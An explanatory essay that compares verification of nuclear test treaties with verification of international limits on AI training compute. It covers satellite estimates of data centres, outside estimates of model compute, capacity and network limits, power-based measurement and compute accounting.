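Verifying the INF Treaty's ban still took a great deal of inspection. Inspectors checked the declared stocks and observed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, each side could also visit the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk because it was still making a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. These measures could not rule out missiles hidden in an undeclared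 warehouse.

A ban on missiles is easier to verify than a ban on small nuclear tests. A missile exists for years, while a nuclear test is over in an instant. A usable missile force also needs launchers, crews and training, which give the verifier more chances to notice it. Missiles have no equivalent of the 20-ton test, since even the smallest banned missile was a large piece of equipment.

The missile ban did have a number in its definition, which eventually led to a dispute. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile to a range of more than 500 km. Russia later said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. The two governments never resolved the dispute, and the treaty ended in 2019.

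### How far the limit lies above the floor

The difficulty of verifying a cap on nuclear tests depends on how far the cap is above the smallest explosion the verifier can reliably detect. The 150 kt limit was so far above that size that the verifier mainly needed to measure yields accurately and, for some methods, to have access to the test site.

A cap near the detection floor, such as 1 kt, would require the same difficult search as a ban, plus an accurate measurement of yield. Suppose a state muffled a 5 kt test by a factor of 20. It would look like a 0.25 kt test, and an analyst who correctly identified it as nuclear could still take it for a legal one. Under a ban, identifying the test as nuclear would be enough to establish a violation.

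Verifying a complete ban mainly requires sensitive detection and a search of the whole world. It may also require access to a suspected test site, but unlike a CORRTEX crew, the inspectors would arrive after the explosion, and the host would deny having tested there.

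## What can be learned about training compute from outside a data centre

An agreement on AI could order a state to switch off its AI chips, forbid it to train models, or let it train them up to some number of operations. Each of these rules requires the verifier to find out something different:

| Rule | What the verifier has to find out |
|---|---|
| Shutdown: no AI chips may run | Whether the machines are on |
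| Training ban: chips may run, but may not train models | Whether the machines are on, and what they are doing |
| Training cap: no training run may exceed N operations | All of that, and how many operations each run has used |

A shutdown is the easiest rule to check from a distance, because running chips draw electricity and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests detecting the heat with infrared satellites and measuring the power that reaches a site. At a building full of AI chips, either sign would point to a violation, whatever the chips were working on. A building that also houses ordinary servers would be harder to judge, since those servers would stay on.

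The verifier also has to know where the buildings are, and a state could put one underground or inside a power plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking the chips over searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could count the existing chips and install cameras to check that none left the site. New chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. However, anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could have another device answer in its place from somewhere else.

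A training ban is harder to verify because the same chips do training and inference, and both produce heat. The pattern of power use might distinguish the two, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise its training. They think it could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would supply readings from known types of workload. Seismologists needed explosions of known yield for a similar reason.

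To verify a training cap, Scher and Thiergart would locate the chips, set aside the sites that are too small for a large run, and check how the remaining sites are being used. They conclude that this "appears difficult". Ideally, they would consider an agreement based on safety cases rather than a cap. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe, but they thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss such an agreement in detail.

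### From chips to operations

Four quantities determine how much work a cluster does:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × time

A chip's peak rate is the most operations it can perform per second, and its utilization is the share of that rate it achieves. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

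A verifier who knew all four numbers exactly still couldn't tell whether the developer had broken a cap of 10^26. The computation could have been one run at three times the limit, thirty legal runs of 10^25, or three months of answering users' questions. Analysts of Soviet tests rarely had this problem, because a seismic wave normally came from a single explosion. Their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, but they were estimates of yield, which the treaty limited.

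A small cluster doesn't prove compliance either, because a developer can make up for fewer chips by training for longer. With 5,000 of the same chips, a training run would reach 10^25 operations in about 58 days and 10^26 in about 19 months.

Capacity does give an upper bound on training compute. If a site with 1,000 such chips opened two years ago, no run done entirely there can have exceeded 10^26 operations, because reaching that total would take more than three years even at full speed. The bound is too high to be useful for large clusters, which are the sites a verifier would worry about most.

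Wasil and colleagues propose another way to estimate the total, which is to convert the energy reaching a data center into an approximate number of operations. They warn that such a coarse measurement may reveal only large violations. Huawei's chips also perform fewer operations than Nvidia's for the same electricity, so a formula based on Nvidia chips would overestimate the operations at a Huawei site, much as the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields. Even a perfect energy reading would give only one total for everything the site had done, so it would not show how much computation went into a particular training run.

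### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity reasonably well. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a large campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on and around each building in satellite images, then used the units' type, size and number to estimate how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the machines inside can draw.

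The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In one image, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans on several towers had colored "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning. By November 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating.

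Cottier and Bye couldn't tell from the images which chips were inside, so they inferred the models from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after their sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare different makes, they converted the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and got 81,000, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

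The top of that range is about four times the bottom. In 1974 the US government accepted a range about as wide for its estimates of Soviet yields, a factor of 2 in either direction at the 90 percent level. This is a good result for a site that nobody from Epoch AI inspected.

The estimate of Horinger's capacity is of little use for verifying a training cap, though. An H100 has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, the central estimate implies that the site could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the ends of the range give 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26. All three figures are above 10^26, but none is evidence that a run that large took place. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, could do 10^26 operations in under three days. According to Huawei's documents, the servers at Horinger are designed mainly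 for training large models and for inference, so identifying the equipment doesn't show which of the two it is used for.

Huawei also wasn't hiding the site. Cottier and Bye had the company's documents and a public disclosure about the fourth building, and the cooling towers were in plain view. A state that was breaking an agreement would presumably make this information harder to get.

### Estimates for Claude

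Estimating the compute behind a particular model is much harder. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many had used far less and that people often overestimated the compute behind them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to backslashN, which cited a clarification by McCandlish.

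In the article he published at the same time, Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress. Better methods had come to account for most of the growth in what models could do, so total training compute had become a poor guide to a model's abilities. Outsiders who assumed that a much better model must have taken much more compute would have tended to overestimate how much it took.

Anthropic gave an upper limit for each model rather than a total, so its figures are of limited use for calibrating estimates. An analyst who had estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that used less than 10^26 now knows that the estimate was more than three times too high, but can't rule out that it was 30 times too high.

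Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, showed how much they depend on assumptions when he revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models. He infers a model's size partly from the company's profit on serving it. A larger model costs more to run, so the price and profit margin together suggest a size, but only if the analyst also assumes how efficiently the chips work. The analyst can then estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb, about six operations per weight for each token (usually a word or part of one). In some models only some of the weights are active for any one token, and the rule counts only those.

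| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Operations, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| Format of the numbers | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

The revision divided the number of operations by four but the number of chips only by two. The difference comes from the number format. An H100 performs 8-bit operations, which are less precise, about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the ratio is 4.4, according to Nesov. So a verifier who knew the number of chips, their utilization and the length of a run could still misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two to four. An agreement would also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If it did, a developer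 could exceed the cap by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, without adding chips or training time.

Nesov calls these numbers guesses. He adjusted the revised one to fit Anthropic's ceiling, so the fit isn't evidence that the method works. The episode shows that a well-informed outsider could change an estimate fourfold after reading one sentence from the developer. A verifier can't rely on that kind of help, because the developer's declaration is what it is supposed to check.

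Other public figures were further apart. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated the leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is at least ten times the compute used for most of the year's Claude models. Both statements could be true, because Sacks was referring to leading models in general. But he was arguing against a legal threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic had supported since June, so each side had a reason to emphasize its own figure. Someone with only the public record couldn't have said within a factor of ten how much compute it took to train a typical frontier model.

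### Limiting what a verifier can see

If outsiders can estimate a site's capacity but not the size of a run, an agreement could limit capacity instead. The United States followed the same reasoning in 1960 when it proposed limiting nuclear tests by seismic magnitude, which was what the instruments recorded. Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of limit, one on the operations in a training run and one on the computing capacity or networking of a data centre. A limit on capacity is easier to check from outside, and it restricts how quickly anyone could exceed the limit on operations.

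The formula shows how low a capacity limit would have to be. Suppose the parties want to make sure no single site can exceed 10^26 operations in a year. They have to assume that the chips run at their full rate, because a cheater might achieve more than 40 percent utilization. A site could then have at most about 3,200 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. For a cap of 10^25, the limit would be about 320 chips.

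Horinger's estimated capacity is about 25 times the higher of those limits, and Colossus 2's is more than 350 times. The parties would have to break up the largest data centers even if those sites only answered users' questions. A limit that is easy to verify would therefore prohibit much activity that nobody wanted to stop. A higher limit would interfere less but would let a large run finish sooner.

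There is an argument for limiting total computing capacity despite its drawbacks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. Yet he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. If he is right, a developer could keep advancing under a cap on single runs, while a limit on total capacity would slow all of this work.

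A limit on the number of chips would also restrict some developers more than others. By Cottier and Bye's figures, a Huawei 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each equivalent to about 2.5. Under a limit of 5,000 chips per site, a developer using B200s or B300s could do more than three times as much computing as one using 910Cs. The parties could set the limit in H100 equivalents instead, but they would then have to agree on how to rate each new chip.

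A capacity limit would still involve estimation. If the limit were 100,000 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's range for Horinger would extend both above and below it, and a government relying on satellite images would not know whether to allege a violation. But inspectors could resolve the question by counting the chips on site, which a host might accept more readily than an audit of its training runs.

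An agreement can also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. This restricts training much more than text inference, because training a model across several groups requires sending far more data over the slow links. Each group works on different data, and the groups must repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is about a terabyte, as much data as 170 million answers of a thousand words.

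At 40 percent utilization, 128 chips with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second would take about six years to perform 10^25 operations on their own, and about 62 years to perform 10^26. As long as the slow link prevents the groups from working together, the verifier doesn't have to measure any run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably build such limits with minor changes to existing technology. The verifier would need physical access and continued monitoring, but no access to code. The limits could fail if developers find ways to train with much less communication, because a link that was once too slow might then be fast enough.

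Algorithmic progress weakens any limit on cluster size. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 let a developer get the same result with about a third of the compute. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need 10^26, and 5,000 chips could train it in 19 months instead of almost five years. Plan A, one of two longer-term schemes that Dean and Larsen suggest as a follow-up to their proposal, seems vulnerable to this. According to backslashN, Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan had assumed, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long. The parties could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but each reduction would add sites to watch.

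Some proposals avoid counting either chips or operations. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing common limits on pretraining loss, which is closer to what a model has learned, but outsiders can't see it unless the developer publishes it. Loss can also rank models wrongly. In figures reproduced by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability while o3 scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

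### One run at many sites

The main weakness of a per-site limit is that a developer can split one training run across several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have the same capacity as the 100,000-chip cluster. With no loss of efficiency, they would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, with each site performing only 5 × 10^24. Slow connections between sites would reduce utilization, but even at half speed the run would take less than two months.

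A customer who rents chips can split a training run across several accounts or cloud companies, so that each company has a record of only one part. Each part may be legal on its own, just as each explosion in an illegal salvo could be. The verifier has to establish which parts belong to the same run before it can add up their compute.

While training is unrestricted, developers have good reasons to put a large run in a few large data centers, which satellites can find. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to change this, because anyone still attempting a large run once it is illegal will probably spread it across more sites. The ease of finding sites like Horinger today is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier would find under a cap. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centers may be necessary.

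Researchers trying to detect training runs divided among several sites look for features the parts still share. One is communication, since the sites have to exchange corrections to the same model. Limiting each site's outside connections would slow that exchange, and monitoring those connections could reveal attempts to get around the limit. Both measures work only at sites the verifier knows about.

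Missing chips may be the best clue to unknown sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for imports well beyond what a region's declared data centers need. A verifier could also compare the number of chips that factories have sold with the number it has located, but the gap can be large. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 11 percent of them by August. Most of the remaining chips, roughly 800,000, are probably in ordinary data centers, but a verifier would have to find those before it could say that none were missing.

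Staff are another source of information, and a training run at 20 sites is likely to involve more of them than a run at one. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and legal protection for insiders who report violations. They also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a determined government could prevent its employees from contacting a verifier.

Several imperfect methods may cover each other's gaps, but only if they fail independently. The same was true when seismologists combined different seismic waves. A small site gives off little heat, draws little power and needs few imported chips, so keeping a site small could defeat the methods that track all three. Interviews and checks at chip factories may add more, because they don't depend on the size of the site.

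Most of these methods are still designs. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development before use. Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification system and another tries to catch it. They also doubted that inspectors could detect an unauthorized training run just by entering a data center, and wrote that inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity.

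## Estimating the operations in a training run

A verifier with access to a developer's records or machines can try to estimate the size of a single training run, not just the site's capacity. The records allow two calculations, one based on the model's design and the other on how many hours the chips ran. Instruments connected to the machines add a physical measurement, usually of electricity use.

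### Counting from the model's design

A language model's weights are also called parameters, and during training the model uses each one about once for every token of text. Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many. Together they take six, which explains the rule of thumb that Nesov used for the Claude models:

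C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this estimate with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

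The simple rule omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text, and only about 5 percent of Llama's training used very long texts. A developer that trained mainly on long texts would need the detailed count.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it works for a rule that requires advance notice. It is less useful to a verifier, because both N and D come from the developer, who may also regard them as trade secrets.

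### Counting from chip records

The other calculation uses the capacity formula (chips × peak rate × utilization × time), but with figures from the developer's logs instead of satellite images. Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it can't show what each operation was for. If a rule counts some kinds of work and exempts others, the developer has to run them on separate chips or estimate the split.

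Utilization is usually the least certain of the four figures. According to Erben and colleagues, it typically falls between 20 and 60 percent when developers train language models. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. A verifier who knew only that and a training time of 68 days could estimate the total only as between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Logs of actual utilization would remove most of that uncertainty, provided they were genuine.

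Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both calculations and compare them. Earlier research found that the two usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of 2 even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

Agreement may mean less than it seems to, however. Developers commonly report utilization as "model FLOPs utilization", which Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define as

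utilization = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak rate

If a developer puts this figure into the capacity formula, the peak rate cancels out, leaving the number of tokens times the operations per token, which is the design-based calculation again. The two results will then match even if the developer has misstated the number of tokens. The comparison is an independent check only if the utilization comes from another source, such as a record of how busy the chips were.

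Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing declarations can't expose a developer who falsifies them consistently. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold might catch a careless lie, but it would miss a developer that exceeded a cap by 50%.

### The EU's margin of error

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both calculations. Developers may use any method that, in their "best judgement", is accurate to within 30 percent of the estimate they report, but they must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

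A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could describe a model above or below the threshold. This is tolerable for a rule that triggers paperwork, and some developers have to estimate before training is complete. But the 30 percent margin has no confidence level and describes a developer's honest opinion of its own figures, so it is little guide to how accurately an outsider could measure the run.

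One of the European Commission's worked examples shows why the assumed utilization matters. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission started from 370,000 hours of H100 use, assumed 50 percent utilization and got 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the rule of six, the model would have had to train on roughly 100 trillion tokens to use that many operations, but the largest token count given for any other model in the list is 36 trillion. The real utilization may have been far below 50 percent, or the chips may have spent some of those hours on other work. The example gives no token count, so readers can't tell.

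Under the guidelines, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count. The count excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of reward models (which grade another model's answers).

These choices can change a total as much as measurement error does. Erben and colleagues' criteria would exclude synthetic data, since a developer can reuse it to train other models, though they noted that the EU's AI Act lists it. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25 percent of the pre-training compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can have an even larger effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute. The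 Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training.

### Measuring electricity

Every operation uses energy, so a meter could in principle check the developer's figures. A research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tried this first on a small hobbyist computer. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports an average error of 4.5 percent over 21 miniature training runs, with almost no overall bias. The researcher repeatedly calibrated the method on 14 of the runs and tested it on the other seven. In 59 percent of those trials, at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10 percent.

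In 2026 the same researcher moved on to two Nvidia V100s, old data center chips that developers once used to train frontier models. The researcher wrote 91 synthetic workloads that imitated language model training but used random tokens. The workloads differed in model width and depth, text length and the amount of data processed at once. Three didn't keep both chips busy at least 80 percent of the time, so the researcher dropped them and ran the other 88 ten times each.

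To get the true number of operations, software recorded the size of every matrix the chips multiplied. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations. The estimator didn't have access to that count or to the workload's code. It had three signals: the power the chips drew, how often their memory was active, and how much data passed between them. It converted energy to operations as follows:

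operations = (energy above idle − memory energy − data-transfer energy − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher had to calibrate the constants in this formula. They used a random two-thirds of the workloads as known cases, then tested the estimator on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Method | Median error | Equivalent factor of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
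| Formula with all three signals | 15.1 percent | 1.56 |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9 percent | 1.46 |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4 percent | 1.35 |

Adding signals to the formula made it less accurate, as happened when seismologists combined several magnitudes for Novaya Zemlya. Two versions of the neural network, one that estimated the operations directly and one that corrected the power-only formula, each had a median error of 10.4 percent.

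The researcher reported only the median errors. The factors in the last column are converted from those medians, assuming that the errors are unbiased and log-normal. On a bell curve, half the errors are smaller than 0.67 standard deviations and 95 percent are smaller than 1.96, so the 95 percent limit is about 2.9 times the median error. A median error of 10.4 percent is about 0.104 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by 2.9 gives 0.30, and e^0.30 is 1.35.

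That accuracy is close to the factor of 1.3 the US government claimed for CORRTEX. If it held for real training runs, a run 50 percent over a cap would appear legal only about one time in 250. A run 13 percent over, the same excess as a 170 kt test when the limit is 150 kt, would appear legal about one time in five.

### Why the factor may not hold

A median is a poor guide to the rare large errors, which the bell curve may fit badly, as it probably does for seismic yields. The three-signal formula's estimates were off by more than 20 percent for many of the 88 workloads.

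The errors also seem largely specific to each workload. Each workload was run ten times, and the published comparison uses the middle estimate, which should remove most of the scatter between runs. The remaining error is closer to a bias specific to the workload's design, so measuring the same training run again wouldn't reduce it.

Calibration worked as well as it did partly because the known workloads resembled the unknown ones, with all of them using the same two chips and the same 16-bit number format. A frontier run lasts months on tens of thousands of newer chips and may use several formats. The experiment was tiny by comparison, since two V100s at full speed would need more than 12,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

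The power readings came from the chips' own sensors. In a real inspection the developer would control those sensors, so a verifier would want a separate meter. Even a perfect meter might not measure the quantity the rule limits. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Commission's guidelines exclude this repeated work, but the chips still use energy to do it. Repeating the whole forward pass would bring the work to about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more than the total counted under the guidelines.

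Deliberate attempts to mislead the estimator raised its error. In the worst case, its estimate was 41 percent too low, which would let a run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations pass for one of 10^26. The factor of 1.35 therefore applies, at best, to workloads that nobody has tried to disguise. The same researcher designed the estimator and tried to defeat it, and acknowledged this limitation. Separate teams might have found better attacks or defenses.

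### Other experiments

Enskat and Wiesner did the opposite, predicting a chip's power from its utilization. They measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip from Nvidia and AMD. Within each type, power rose roughly linearly with utilization. The predictions had an average error of around 10 percent with one line per chip type, and around 1 percent with a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size (the amount of data processed at once).

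A verifier would have to use those lines in reverse, estimating utilization from power, which magnifies the error because chips draw a good deal of power even when they do little arithmetic. On Nvidia's A100, each extra percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, and with the largest batches the chip averaged 307 watts at 28 percent utilization. A 10 percent error in power would be 31 watts, or nearly 7 points of utilization, which would make the estimated number of operations wrong by about a quarter.

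The more detailed calibration would remove most of that error. But the verifier would need to know the number format and batch size, which normally means asking the developer. It would also need separate calibrations for different chips, since the slope of the line on the A100 was 3.7 times the slope on AMD's MI210. Enskat and Wiesner tested only single chips, so their figures leave out the power a cluster uses for communication.

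Estimating the operations is harder if the developer is trying to cheat. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded from measurements on A100s that energy per operation varies too much for power draw alone to put more than a weak limit on hidden computation. They found that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can set a much tighter limit.

Electrical measurements have been more successful at identifying training than at measuring it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned what a chip's electric current looked like during permitted work, then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training that had been deliberately disguised. The result depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, and it comes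 from only 23 hours of data, collected in a laboratory rather than a data center. Such an alarm would still be useful evidence under a training ban, but it would not give the size of the run, which is needed to verify a cap.

To measure training runs accurately, verifiers need data from large runs of known size. Seismologists lacked the equivalent data for nuclear tests before 1988. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes a shared public archive of such data for training runs. It argues that leading AI companies have large enough runs but probably won't publish labeled measurements of them, while independent researchers will publish but don't have the machines. Publicly funded projects could both carry out large runs and publish the measurements. The paper suggests starting in Switzerland, where researchers trained Apertus, an open model, on the Alps cluster, which has more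 than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips.

At first, such an archive would rely on the chips' own sensors and on volunteers, so it couldn't catch a cheater by itself. But it could show whether an error of about 10 percent on two old chips stays about the same on thousands of modern ones.

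## Keeping accounts of all the operations performed

A verifier who measures one declared training run perfectly still learns nothing about the runs that the developer didn't declare. Analysts of large nuclear tests didn't have this problem, because seismometers around the world record a 150 kt explosion whether or not the testing state announces it. But training is one of many uses of machines that work all day, so people outside the building may not notice when a run starts or ends.

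A verifier enforcing a cap of 10^26 operations per run therefore needs evidence about everything the chips did, including work unrelated to training. The main proposal for getting this evidence is compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of known chips add up to all the work those chips could have done.

### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to AI chips. A developer that reports a run of 3 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25 has declared it incorrectly. If the developer reports all its legal runs accurately but leaves out an illegal one, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

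Their scheme amounts to five steps:

1. Owners register every large group of AI chips.
2. Users declare what each group did, and supply the models, data and code.
3. The verifier re-runs random samples of the declared work, to check that the declarations are correct.
4. The verifier compares the declared work with what the registered chips could have done, to check that nothing is missing.
5. The verifier searches for chips that nobody registered.

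Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would log traces of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it produced those weights. Inspectors would re-run parts of the recorded training and track chips from the factory onward.

A cheater will target the easiest step to defeat, so Baker and colleagues treat the scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest step. Small evasions can also add up. A developer could do half of an illegal run on registered chips and the other half at a hidden site, so Baker and colleagues suggest designing each check to catch violations half as large as those the agreement is meant to stop.

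### Re-running samples

During training, a developer saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals. The verifier picks two neighboring snapshots at random, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the verifier picks random prompts and checks whether the declared model gives the declared answers.

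Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will hit at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of records a verifier must check at random depends on the share that are false, not on the total. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have about a 96 percent chance of revealing misreporting that affects 0.1 percent of records. Suppose that a country's chips perform 10^28 operations a year and a developer disguises a training run of 10^26 as inference. If every record covers the same amount of computing, 1 percent of them are false, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one. For a disguised run of 10^24, the verifier would need about 30,000 checks to have the same chance.

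But a match doesn't prove that the declared work took place. A developer could supply code that copies finished weights out of the "training data" instead of calculating them, and a re-run of that code would still match. It could also splice together pieces of different runs. The false joins would be so rare that random checks would probably miss them, so the verifier would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

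Baker and colleagues suggest further defenses. The verifier could require the developer to start from weights that it can confirm are random, and to present the training data in a random order. It can also test whether each snapshot has memorized the data it saw most recently, as models normally do. Random order defeats any trick that depends on carefully arranged data, but it isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Researchers had tried these defenses in only a few experiments when Baker and colleagues wrote.

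A cap gives developers more reasons to misreport than a ban does, because the size of each run matters. A developer might declare a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as three runs of 4 × 10^25, each starting where the last one stopped. To catch this, the verifier has to trace every model's starting weights, either to random numbers or to an earlier model whose operations then count toward the total. A developer might also exaggerate its permitted work to explain chip time it used for something else. It could claim to have done the same job twice, or pad its code with calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to counter.

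Re-running an honestly reported calculation doesn't always reproduce the original result exactly, because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order they become available, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheater may be able to keep false results close enough to be accepted.

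For inference, the simplest remedy is to use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. The developer also has to record the model's random choices and which requests it processed together. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, but this is possible even at large scale, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic machines. When work can be reproduced exactly, a single mismatch would be good evidence of a false record, because hardware errors are very rare.

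Re-running checks only the records that the developer has handed over. If the developer left an illegal run out, every sample could still match the records.

### Balancing the books

To find missing work, the verifier needs to know how much computing the registered chips did in total. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare that total with the declarations. One counts the hours that the chips were active and calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

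hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days, they are active for 21.6 million chip-hours. The developer declares 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which accounts for all of those hours if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak rate. But if the developer has secretly found a way to reach 50 percent, the declared work took only 80 percent of the time, and the developer could have used the rest for another 7.8 × 10^24 operations without leaving a gap in the accounts.

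Baker and colleagues would guard against this by assuming the best utilization anyone could achieve. But if that is 50 percent, an honest developer that manages only 40 percent cannot account for a fifth of its chip-hours. They suggest helping such developers become more efficient, perhaps with payment.

The verifier could instead estimate total operations from the chips' power use, with the errors described in the previous section. If the estimates for 100 equal sites each had an independent error of 10 percent, the combined total would be off by about 1 percent, but adding the estimates together would not reduce any bias they shared.

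The kind of work matters too, because different chips suit different tasks. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server's readings could mean either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server's could mean either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could do the 200-operation task on each server and declare the 100-operation one. The declarations would fit the readings but omit half the operations. The verifier could counter this by rejecting declarations that assign tasks to machines poorly suited to them.

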